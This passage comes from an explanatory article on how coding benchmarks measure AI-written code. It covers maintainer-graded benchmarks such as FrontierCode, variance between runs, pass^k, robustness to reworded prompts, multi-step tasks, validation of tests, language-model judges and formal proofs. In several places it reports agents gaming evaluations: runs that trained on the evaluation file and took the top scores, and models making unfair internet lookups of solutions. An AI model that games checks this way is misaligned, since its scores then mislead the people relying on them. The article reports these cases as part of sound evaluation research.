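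It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for current models is unknown.

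### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a repeatable benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They kept the descriptions short, so a model has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code. They also wrote the grading criteria, which combine several kinds of check:

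| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It must pass hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the patch |
| Does the project still build and follow its style rules? | The project's commands must finish without an error |
| Do the model's own tests detect the problem? | They must fail on the old code |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It must stay within limits on files and lines, and a language model may check where the changes are |
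| Is the code well written? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written instructions |

Adapting the tests addresses a common cause of false fails. In the pyreverse task, for example, the tool could replace `get_annotation` in the test file with whatever name the patch uses. But the tool can also edit the submitted code, so it might accidentally fix a real fault.

The check on the model's own tests also has the "error2pass" problem. If a task asks for a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code, even if the test checks nothing useful.

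A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would insist on before merging. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark averages scores over five attempts per task, and since version 1.1 an attempt also scores zero if the model made unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

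One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The maintainer of a C++ project asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print warnings to the standard error stream, and wanted it used everywhere the code prints a warning. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so no test of behaviour could detect the difference. The patch still scores zero, because if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

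This criterion resembles the overly strict tests in SWE-bench, since the description doesn't explain how to handle long warnings. But a competent developer could work out the reason from the function's purpose, whereas nobody could work out the name `get_annotation`. Still, a reviewer could ask for this change in one sentence, and the model could make it in seconds. Like METR's study, FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would accept the first version, which is a much harder standard than producing an acceptable version with feedback.

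Cognition checks the criteria in several ways:

1. The author of a task plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin looks for further ways to cheat.
2. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid.
3. The author writes four solutions of differing quality, to check that the criteria spread them out between 0 and 100%.
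4. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task. For a random subset, researchers also solve it themselves.

The first two steps test directly for false passes and false fails, which few benchmark makers do before release. It is harder to judge how well these steps work. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. Outsiders can't check the figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Cognition also sells a product in the field it is measuring.

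Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps the same method but uses larger tasks, including security fixes and performance work, from more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers requirements that a model should infer. For instance, if a description reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, a thorough patch fixes both.

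| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

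The top two models lost 9 to 11 points, while the other six lost 19 to 27, so the newer version separates the leaders from the rest much more clearly.

A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, so it cleared every blocker in at least that share of its attempts, and probably more.

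The scores also depend heavily on which tasks Cognition includes. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but 13.4% on the hardest 50. The gap between a FrontierCode score and a SWE-bench score therefore doesn't measure how many passing patches are unmergeable, because the tasks differ as well as the grading. METR's study is better evidence of how many are, because it applied both standards to the same patches.

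It would also help to know how ordinary human work scores on FrontierCode. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found unhandled edge cases in the originals. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own code. Some changes that maintainers merged would probably fail FrontierCode's blockers, much as METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the fixes their projects had already accepted.

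### Security, robustness and speed

Functional tests usually check that a program does what it should, but a security flaw is often something extra that the program does. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns a file from a shared folder. A simple solution joins the folder's path to the requested name, and it passes a test that requests `report.txt`. But a request for `../passwords.txt` may return a file from outside the folder. Reviewers look for this kind of flaw, but a test of normal use won't find it.

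To measure the problem, a benchmark should report both the share of programs that work and the share that work and are also secure. Scoring the two properties separately can mislead, as RAL-Bench shows. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, had 16 models write applications based on 38 real Python projects. Each model received a short description and the names of the modules that the tests would call, then wrote the whole application in one go. Pan and colleagues kept only tests that the original project passed.

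No model passed more than 45% of the functional tests. These models are old and couldn't run or correct their code, so current agents would probably do much better. But the other properties will still be hard to measure in code that doesn't fully work.

For security, Pan and colleagues ran a scanner that looks for risky patterns in the code. If it reports g high-risk problems in the model's application and b in the original, the security score is

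S = min(1, (b + 1)/(g + 1))

An application with three such problems scores 25% if the original has none. GPT-3.5-Turbo shared the highest average security score, 97.4%, even though it passed only 30% of the functional tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed the most functional tests, 43.9%, but scored 76.8% for security. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably isn't better at writing secure code, since an application with half its features missing has less code in which a scanner can find a problem.

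RAL-Bench uses about four extra tests per application to measure robustness, which is how well a program copes with invalid or unexpected input. GPT-4o had the best robustness score, 84.1%, but passed 27.5% of the functional tests. One possible reason is that some robustness tests may give the program bad input and expect an error, so a program that raises errors for nearly everything would pass them.

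The efficiency score has the opposite bias. It compares the original's running time with that of the model's application:

E = min(1, T_original / T_model)

An application that takes twice as long as the original scores 50%, but one that fails any of the efficiency tests scores zero. GPT-5.2's average of 42.8% could mean that all its applications ran at less than half the original's speed, or that 43% of them passed the tests and were as fast as the original while the rest failed. To distinguish these cases, a benchmark would have to report speed separately for the applications that pass.

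The models' average combined quality scores on RAL-Bench, about 50%, are better than they look, because the original project would score only 82%. The benchmark's formula for maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code, gives 50% to an application that exactly matches the original, and maintainability makes up 36% of the combined score.

### Do newer models write more maintainable patches?

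Comparing only patches that pass avoids some of these problems. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the later Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with the later DeepSeek V3.2. All four attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with the same agent software and a limit of $0.50 per task. The newer models each solved 133 tasks, compared with 108 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79 for DeepSeek R1.

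To compare quality fairly, Sun and colleagues used only the tasks that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They analyzed the patches with CodeQL, which looks for patterns linked to bugs, security weaknesses and poor maintainability, and CodeScene, which rates how complex and hard to maintain the code is. They also measured processor time and memory use during the tests.

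Neither tool showed a clear improvement in the newer models. This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because the tools rarely found any difference. CodeQL's results were identical for 66 of the 71 Claude pairs. Even if the newer model had been better in all five remaining pairs, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time, so the comparison could not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 used only about 2% more memory.

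The selection of tasks also limits the result. The tasks that both models solved are probably among the easier ones, and 57 of the 71 in the Claude comparison come from Django. The comparison leaves out the tasks that only the newer model solved, where better design might matter more.

The tools' warnings also don't match maintainers' judgements of patches. CodeQL reported more problems after the patch than before it for 5% to 15% of each model's patches, and for 50.5% of the developers' own fixes. By that measure, the models' patches are much cleaner than the developers' merged fixes. But METR's reviewers, who didn't know who wrote each patch, accepted human patches almost twice as often as model patches. The studies used different tasks and models, but a difference this large suggests that counting a tool's warnings is a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement.

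One reason may be that these tools can't check whether a change belongs in the project. CodeQL can also report an old problem as new when a patch moves the code that contains it. DeepSeek V3.2's larger patches also tended to add more warnings. Claude Opus 4.6 changed a median of three lines per patch, half as many as Claude Sonnet 4. A reviewer might welcome the smaller patches, but neither tool directly rewards them.

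Few of the common CodeQL warnings concerned security. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which are mostly ordinary bug fixes, and don't take it as evidence that the patches are safe. An earlier study they cite found unsafe uses of library functions and poor input handling in code written by GitHub Copilot in public projects.

### Were tests ever meant to measure this?

A defender of test-based benchmarks could reply that the tests are meant to check only behaviour. They give nearly the same result every time, anyone can rerun them, and they don't depend on a reviewer's taste. Maintainers are much less consistent, as METR's 68% baseline shows. On this view, adding maintainers' preferences to a benchmark would make a narrow but clear measurement vague.

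METR partly agrees. It says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, and objects only to the inference that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real issues. But the reply doesn't cover the patches that maintainers rejected for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, which are behavioural failures that the tests were supposed to detect.

The reply is stronger for code quality, where standards could change. METR points out that projects may review code differently as agents write and review more of it. With the rule about `LOG_WARNING()`, for example, whoever edits the function later doesn't have to find every warning that bypasses it. If an agent can find and update them all in a minute, maintainers may stop insisting on the rule. They could also become stricter, because a project that receives hundreds of machine-written patches has less time to tidy up each one.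 Either way, a function that serves files from the wrong folder would still be a reason to reject a patch.

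## Does a pass rate show how reliably a model writes working code?

A pass rate is an average, so it doesn't show how reliably a model writes working code. A reliable model would produce working code every time, including when someone repeats or rewords a request. On SWE-bench Verified, one open model solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average attempt, but it would solve only 49.1% in all five of five attempts.

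### Two models with the same score

Suppose that model A always solves the same 60% of a benchmark's tasks and always fails the rest, while model B has a 60% chance of solving any task. Both score 60% at pass@1, and they differ only when each gets several attempts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five passes) | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% |
| pass^5 (all five pass) | 60% | 0.6⁵ = 7.8% |

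Model B is more useful to someone who can check each attempt and try again, but Model A is safer for someone who uses the code without checking it, because they can learn which tasks to give the model.

Averaging many runs of the benchmark doesn't separate the two models, since both averages stay at 60%. Model B's score would even look fairly steady, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points between runs of 500 tasks, because good and bad luck on individual tasks mostly cancel out.

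Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate pass^k from m attempts at a task, c of which pass:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Pass^k is the share of possible groups of k attempts at a task that contain only passes, averaged over all tasks. If 3 of 10 attempts at the median task pass, that task's pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07, while its pass@2 is 0.53.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. A task that a model solves with probability p gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the model succeeds half the time. Model A would score 1 and model B 0.04. A model that always fails also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the pass rate.

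One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks for general assistants. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, although accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because they failed the same tasks every time. The benchmarks cover web research and customer service, so the results are only indirect evidence about writing code.

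### Variation between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' pass rates vary between runs. They tested three open models, each with two harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands) and two randomness settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

For the same combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Two of the combinations had these results:

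| Model | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |

Both models fall between models A and B. If Devstral-2 had the same chance of solving every task, its pass^5 would be only 10%, so Devstral-2 is closer to model A. Even so, five attempts at each task would include both passes and failures on about 27% of the tasks.

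One of the randomness settings was a "temperature" of zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable word. The results still varied, because small rounding differences in the hardware and software can change which word is most probable. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, and that difference affected everything the model wrote afterwards.

Runs of the same model can differ even at temperature zero. In one Django task, two such runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also lower scores. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

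This variation makes small differences between models hard to establish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 16σ²/d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5, a two-point gap takes 9 runs of each model and a one-point gap takes 36. Neighbouring entries at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard typically differ by 0.2 points, which would take nearly 900. Even then, the result would only show which model does better on those 500 tasks.

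The value of σ depends on the model and the benchmark, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against treating the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points as a constant. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications, ran several newer models three times each. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last two models' grades differed by 0.001, too little to show which is better.

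A team that tries two agents a few times on its own work can easily pick the wrong one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of harness and model improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing 52 times. Runs of the same pairing typically varied more than the six pairings' averages did. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

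Three attempts were still enough to get a better program, as long as someone rejected the invalid ones before choosing the best. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

Bjarnason and colleagues call a single run per task standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, but they don't report how many follow it. Some newer benchmarks require more runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on a cheaper way to compare coding agents, reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task. DeepSWE uses four, and according to Epoch AI, its leaderboard data includes pass@4 as well as the average. Pass@4 helps distinguish model A, which would score 60%, from model B, which would score 97%.

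### Rewording the request

A benchmark usually describes each task in one way, while users might describe it in many. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, altered the 164 HumanEval prompts in ten ways, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases by GPT-4o. This produced 12,834 new prompts. Five small models then wrote ten programs for each one. The table gives pass@1 for three of the models:

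| Prompt | DeepSeek (6.7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | CodeLlama (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Typos in variable names | 68.9% | 58.5% | 20.0% |
| Typos in the description | 65.4% | 57.5% | 18.9% |
| Paraphrased description | 60.1% | 54.1% | 19.0% |

Typos had little effect on the two stronger models, while paraphrasing lowered their scores by three to eight points. GPT-4o may have omitted or blurred details when it paraphrased, so wording might not explain the whole decrease. Similarly, in the paper's opening example, adding "Avoid the empty string" to a prompt raised the number of correct programs from three to six out of ten, but that phrase gives the model new information.

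The study also reports that paraphrasing moved DeepSeek's pass rate on a task up or down by an average of 17 points. Chance could produce much of that change, because if a model solves a task half the time, two batches of ten programs from the same prompt will differ by about 18 points on average. To measure the effect of wording on individual tasks, the researchers would have needed to run the original prompts twice and compare the differences between those runs with the differences after paraphrasing.

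*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a task description's wording separately from the effect of the information it contains. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in the casual style of real requests to coding agents. When the new version kept all the information, four models' scores on average stayed the same on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on feature requests. None of the eight individual changes was statistically significant.

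Seven models lost an average of 6.4 points when the descriptions also became as sparse as real requests, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. For bug fixes, the most important detail was the code's intended behaviour. Removing it lowered scores by eight points, whereas removing the steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. Some of these losses may be false fails, because the tests still required behaviour that the shortened descriptions no longer mentioned.

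The newer result suggests that wording alone has little effect on average scores for repository tasks, where an agent can look in the code for details the wording leaves unclear. But results on individual tasks can change even when the average doesn't, for example if a new wording makes a model solve ten tasks it failed before and fail ten it used to solve.

Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to paraphrasing than others. They compared average accuracy before and after paraphrasing, so their measure can also miss gains and losses that cancel out.

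### Code that has to survive later changes

Most benchmarks stop once the tests have run, but developers keep extending the code they accept. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on extending code, using 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it step by step to version 5.5. Most steps also include tests of earlier behaviour, and an attempt succeeds only if every step passes.

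Nine models each attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps, but it completed only 18.5% of its attempts. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any model.

In the results, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol had the same pass rate, each completing 28 of 276 attempts (10.1%), but Gemini's successes covered 19 different tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol's covered 15. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 49 attempts, but on only 17 tasks. It succeeded in an average of 2.9 of its four attempts at each task it completed at least once, while Gemini averaged 1.5 on the tasks it completed at least once.

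Across all the models, a step passed 70.2% of the time if the previous step had passed and 14.1% if it had failed. Earlier mistakes probably explain part of this difference, and some tasks are also harder throughout. Zeng and colleagues did not start each step from correct code, which would have separated the two causes.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) provides better evidence that mistakes carry over. Ten agents built 73 features, each in 2 to 10 stages, following how developers had extended the feature in a real project. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked in only 28.5% of runs.

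Agents working on the same stage of the same task passed the tests for new behaviour 72.6% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 29.0% if they had failed it. Task difficulty can't explain that gap, although weaker agents were probably more common among those that had failed. Language models that read the agents' logs traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to an earlier defect. A researcher checked 90 of the models' labels and agreed with all of them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

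Testing only the latest change would have missed many of these problems. Of the 273 runs in which the code passed the tests for the last stage, 69 (25%) failed the tests for the complete feature.

Agents also break code that used to work, though estimates of how often depend on the measure. In FeatureArc, 7.3% of the runs that had passed the new-behaviour tests at every stage failed the final new-behaviour tests for the whole feature. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 11.4% of requirements that had worked failed a later check.

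Models sometimes complete more tasks when the work is split into stages. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 12 models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. This may be because each new request gave the agent another session to work on the code. Reporting failures to the agent raised the figure to 64.1%. But when a stage failed its first check, the agent fully repaired it within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

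Code can also become harder to extend while it still passes its tests. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, track this with a measure called structural erosion. They first give each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. It rose in 77% of the series of changes that agents made to their own programs. In one series, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical branches for each new option.

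Such code plausibly leads to later failures, but the study doesn't establish this. When the researchers told three models to avoid bloated code, erosion fell by a third or more, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell slightly. The longest series had only eight stages, so any benefit of cleaner code may not have had time to appear.

### Which designs can measure reliability?

The usual check runs one program, written from one description, against one version of the code. It contains no information about what the model would write on a second attempt, after a different wording or when the next change arrives. Running the same program again only reveals flaky tests. To measure reliability, the model has to do the work again under the conditions in question:

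| Question | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model succeed every time? | Several new attempts at each task | pass^k alongside pass@1 |
| Does the wording matter? | Several attempts with each wording, including repeats of the original | Changes on each task, compared with the changes between repeats |
| Does the code survive later changes? | A series of changes to the model's own code | Share of series in which all old and new tests pass |

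A few successes are weak evidence that a model will keep succeeding. The formula for test inputs also applies to attempts, so five passes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. Flaky tests can make a model look less reliable than it is. If a test fails correct code 5% of the time, a model that always solves the task will have a pass^5 of 77%.

Weak tests make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that wrote the faulty median function on every attempt would have a pass^5 of 100% on a task that tests only [3, 1, 2].

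## Which checks give stronger guarantees, and at what cost?

Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee, because it covers every permitted input. For short programs, models can now write such proofs for a few cents to a few dollars each. But a proof only shows that the code meets a formal specification, which can be wrong or incomplete. The other checks below cover only a sample of cases, but most also work for repository tasks, which rarely have a formal specification.

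| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | The code obeyed a general rule on many generated inputs | Writing good rules | It misses rare inputs and any error the rule allows |
| Trying the tests on many solutions | The tests separated known right solutions from known wrong ones | Collecting and labelling the solutions | It repeats any mistakes in the labels |
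| Hand-written tests of behaviour | The code did everything the author thought to check | Expert time | It misses what the author didn't think of |
| Language model as judge | A model found no fault | One or more model calls | It accepts wrong code and rejects right code |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its specification on every permitted input | Writing the specification | It accepts wrong code if the specification is weak |

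### Rules instead of answers

An ordinary test requires someone to work out the right answer for each input. A property-based test instead checks a rule that every right answer obeys, using many inputs generated by a tool. For the median of a non-empty list, one such rule is that at least half of the numbers are less than or equal to the result, and at least half are greater than or equal to it.

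The faulty median function satisfies this rule on every list. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, and three of the four numbers are at most 3 while two are at least 3. A different rule, that changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median, catches the bug. The function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] but −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], which breaks the rule, and the check doesn't require knowing that the correct median is 2.5. The sign rule would be weak on its own because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, but the first rule rejects that function.

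EvalPlus needs no rules because it compares each program with a reference solution, but the reference has to be right. Both methods can miss rare faults. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) gives the example of a binary search in Java's standard library, which found the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. In a very large array, the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. The bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested an array that big, and a random generator would be unlikely to produce one.

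A property-based test can show that code is wrong but not that it is right. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) use such tests only to refute statements about a program. Before trying to prove a statement, they search for a counterexample with generated inputs. A counterexample counts once a proof checker confirms it, and statements that survive the search go on to the proof stage.

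### Testing the tests

Running the reference solution and an empty program checks the grading tests against one correct solution and one incorrect one. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dozens of each. For the median task, the correct solutions could include one that always averages the two middle positions and returns 2.0, which would expose a test that accepts only the text "2". The incorrect solutions could include the faulty median function, which would expose a test set that has no even-length list.

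SWEPatchTest measures how well coding agents write tests. Its makers built it from 1,144 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE:

1. A language model scored each task's official tests from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped tasks that scored below 80 and reviewed the results by hand.
2. They removed tasks that were too easy, meaning that a panel of agents consistently wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch. This left 619 tasks.
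3. They collected patches that agents had written with models from seven families, and ran the official tests on them. Patches that passed went into a "correct" pool and the rest into an "incorrect" pool.
4. They removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 patches per pool.

On average, a task has 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. An agent writes tests for the issue, and a script runs them on the old code, the gold patch and every patch in both pools. Three of the models did as follows:

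| Model | Tests fail on old code and pass with gold patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The differences in the last column could be chance. It matters more that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches. On the DeepSWE tasks, they rejected 97% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones. Tests that reject nearly everything can look strong if a benchmark maker tries them only on incorrect solutions.

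The last column makes the tests look worse than they are. A set of tests counts there only if it gives the expected verdict on all of the roughly 134 patches for a task. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, even perfect tests would do this on only about a quarter of the tasks. Some labels are surely wrong, because they come from the official tests, which are imperfect.

One case from Caddy, a web server, shows both kinds of disagreement. Users reported that a setting called `default_bind` failed when they gave it more than one network address. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't, so Sol's tests accepted a patch labeled "incorrect". That label may be wrong, since the issue doesn't mention order. But Sol's tests also rejected a patch labeled "correct" because it didn't produce an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor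 the official tests require.

Scoring one agent on the whole benchmark takes about 84,000 test runs. Benchmark makers could check their own grading tests with far fewer, but they need labels from another source, because labels produced by the grading tests would always match those tests' results. Cognition does this on a small scale for FrontierCode by having each task's author write a second valid solution and several poor ones.

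### Writing the tests from scratch

Tests from a pull request often depend on how the developers wrote their fix. Datacurve avoids this in DeepSWE by commissioning new tasks along with new tests. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer, describes the method. The 113 tasks come from 91 active projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. The people who write the tasks are often maintainers or major contributors, so they know what a realistic change to the project looks like.

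Each task has a prompt, a repository, a reference solution and a set of tests. The prompts average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and state the goal without listing the functions to change or specifying whether the agent should write its own tests. SWE-Bench Pro's prompt says that the tests are taken care of, and Shi reports that this discouraged even strong models from testing their work.

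According to Epoch AI, the agents work without internet access, and the solutions were never merged into the projects. Since version 1.1, the repository has contained no history beyond the starting commit, and the tests run in a separate environment that the agent can't alter.

Shi illustrates the tests with a function called `runHook`, which runs another function that the user supplies. The task is to support both ordinary functions and asynchronous ones, which finish later. One test supplies a function that waits ten milliseconds and then records the word "async", and checks that the word has been recorded when `runHook` finishes. A patch fails if it starts the function without waiting for it to finish. The test doesn't depend on any private helper, so the patch can use any internal design. But the test does call `runHook` by name, so the prompt or the existing code has to supply that name.

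Datacurve's audit found very low error rates for these tests, but Shi's talk page notes that the technical report describes those rates as disagreements between the tests and a language-model judge. If both made the same mistake, the audit would have missed it. SWEPatchTest offers some outside support, since its quality check kept 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, though that check also relied on a language model.

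The main drawback is the labour. Each FrontierCode task took over 40 hours of work. At that rate, 113 tasks would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. This keeps such benchmarks small, which makes their scores less precise. A score of 80% on 113 tasks has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Shi also says that DeepSWE has too few tasks about locating bugs or restructuring code, and that some prompts still hint at a method.

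### Language models as judges

A language model can judge code without tests by reading it alongside the task description. Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by those models or by people. The judges had no reference solution and couldn't run the code. GPT-4-turbo did best, but it accepted half of the wrong functions. If a model solved 60 of 100 tasks and such a judge accepted all 60 correct solutions, the judge would also accept 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so a quarter of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

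GPT-4-turbo is several generations old. Results from 2026 are better, but they depend on what the models are asked to judge. In SWE-ABS, three votes by language models matched the researchers' labels on 98 of 100 altered patches. That task was fairly easy because the models could compare each patch with the gold patch. In the audit of SWE-Gym, the judges worked without the gold patch, and a script had to demonstrate every fault they reported. Even so, of 15 verdicts that a patch was wrong, one human reviewer confirmed only 10 and another confirmed 12.

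Asking a judge for a demonstration helps because anyone can rerun the script. But a demonstration can only prove that a patch is wrong, by showing an input on which it fails. When a judge says a patch is right, it has only failed to find such an input. Shi suggests that DeepSWE might add a judge to accept a wider range of solutions. That would reduce false fails, but it would rely on the judge's approvals, which are less dependable than its demonstrated failures.

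### Auditing the tasks with models

Models can also audit the tasks themselves. This needs far fewer judgements than grading every submission, and people can review the results before anyone uses the benchmark. In SWEPatchTest, the auditing model read the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and considered four questions:

- Is the required behaviour clear, and do the tests check it?
- Could an incomplete fix pass?
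- Could another valid fix fail?
- Do the tests fail on the old code because of the bug, as opposed to a missing library or a time-out?

The model could recommend keeping the task, excluding it or sending it to a person. The check dropped 270 of the 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro (37%), but only 22 of the 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual (7%) and 3 of the 113 from DeepSWE. The Pro figure is close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers judged broken and the 35% that Aggarwal flagged as too strict, but the three audits used different definitions and may not have picked the same tasks.

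Even OpenAI's two reviews of Pro, one by agents and one by engineers, must have differed on at least 49 tasks. A model can quickly find a detail missing from the description and write a fix that violates it, but someone still has to decide whether the fix is reasonable.

### Proving that code is correct

A formal specification describes what code must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. It usually has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. A proof shows that every allowed input leads to a result that satisfies the postcondition. In Lean, a widely used proof system, a small program called the kernel checks each step. Dafny and Verus, two program verifiers, rely more on an automatic solver.

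A specification for the median might say:

- **Precondition:** the list is not empty.
- **Postcondition:** at least half of the numbers are less than or equal to the result, and at least half are greater than or equal to it.

The postcondition is the first rule from the section on property-based testing, and the faulty median function satisfies it for every non-empty list. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof that the function meets its specification, even though the function returns the wrong answer for [1, 2, 3, 4]. To exclude the function, the specification must define the median of an even-length list as the mean of the two middle values. That makes the specification almost as detailed as the program, and its author can make the same mistakes.

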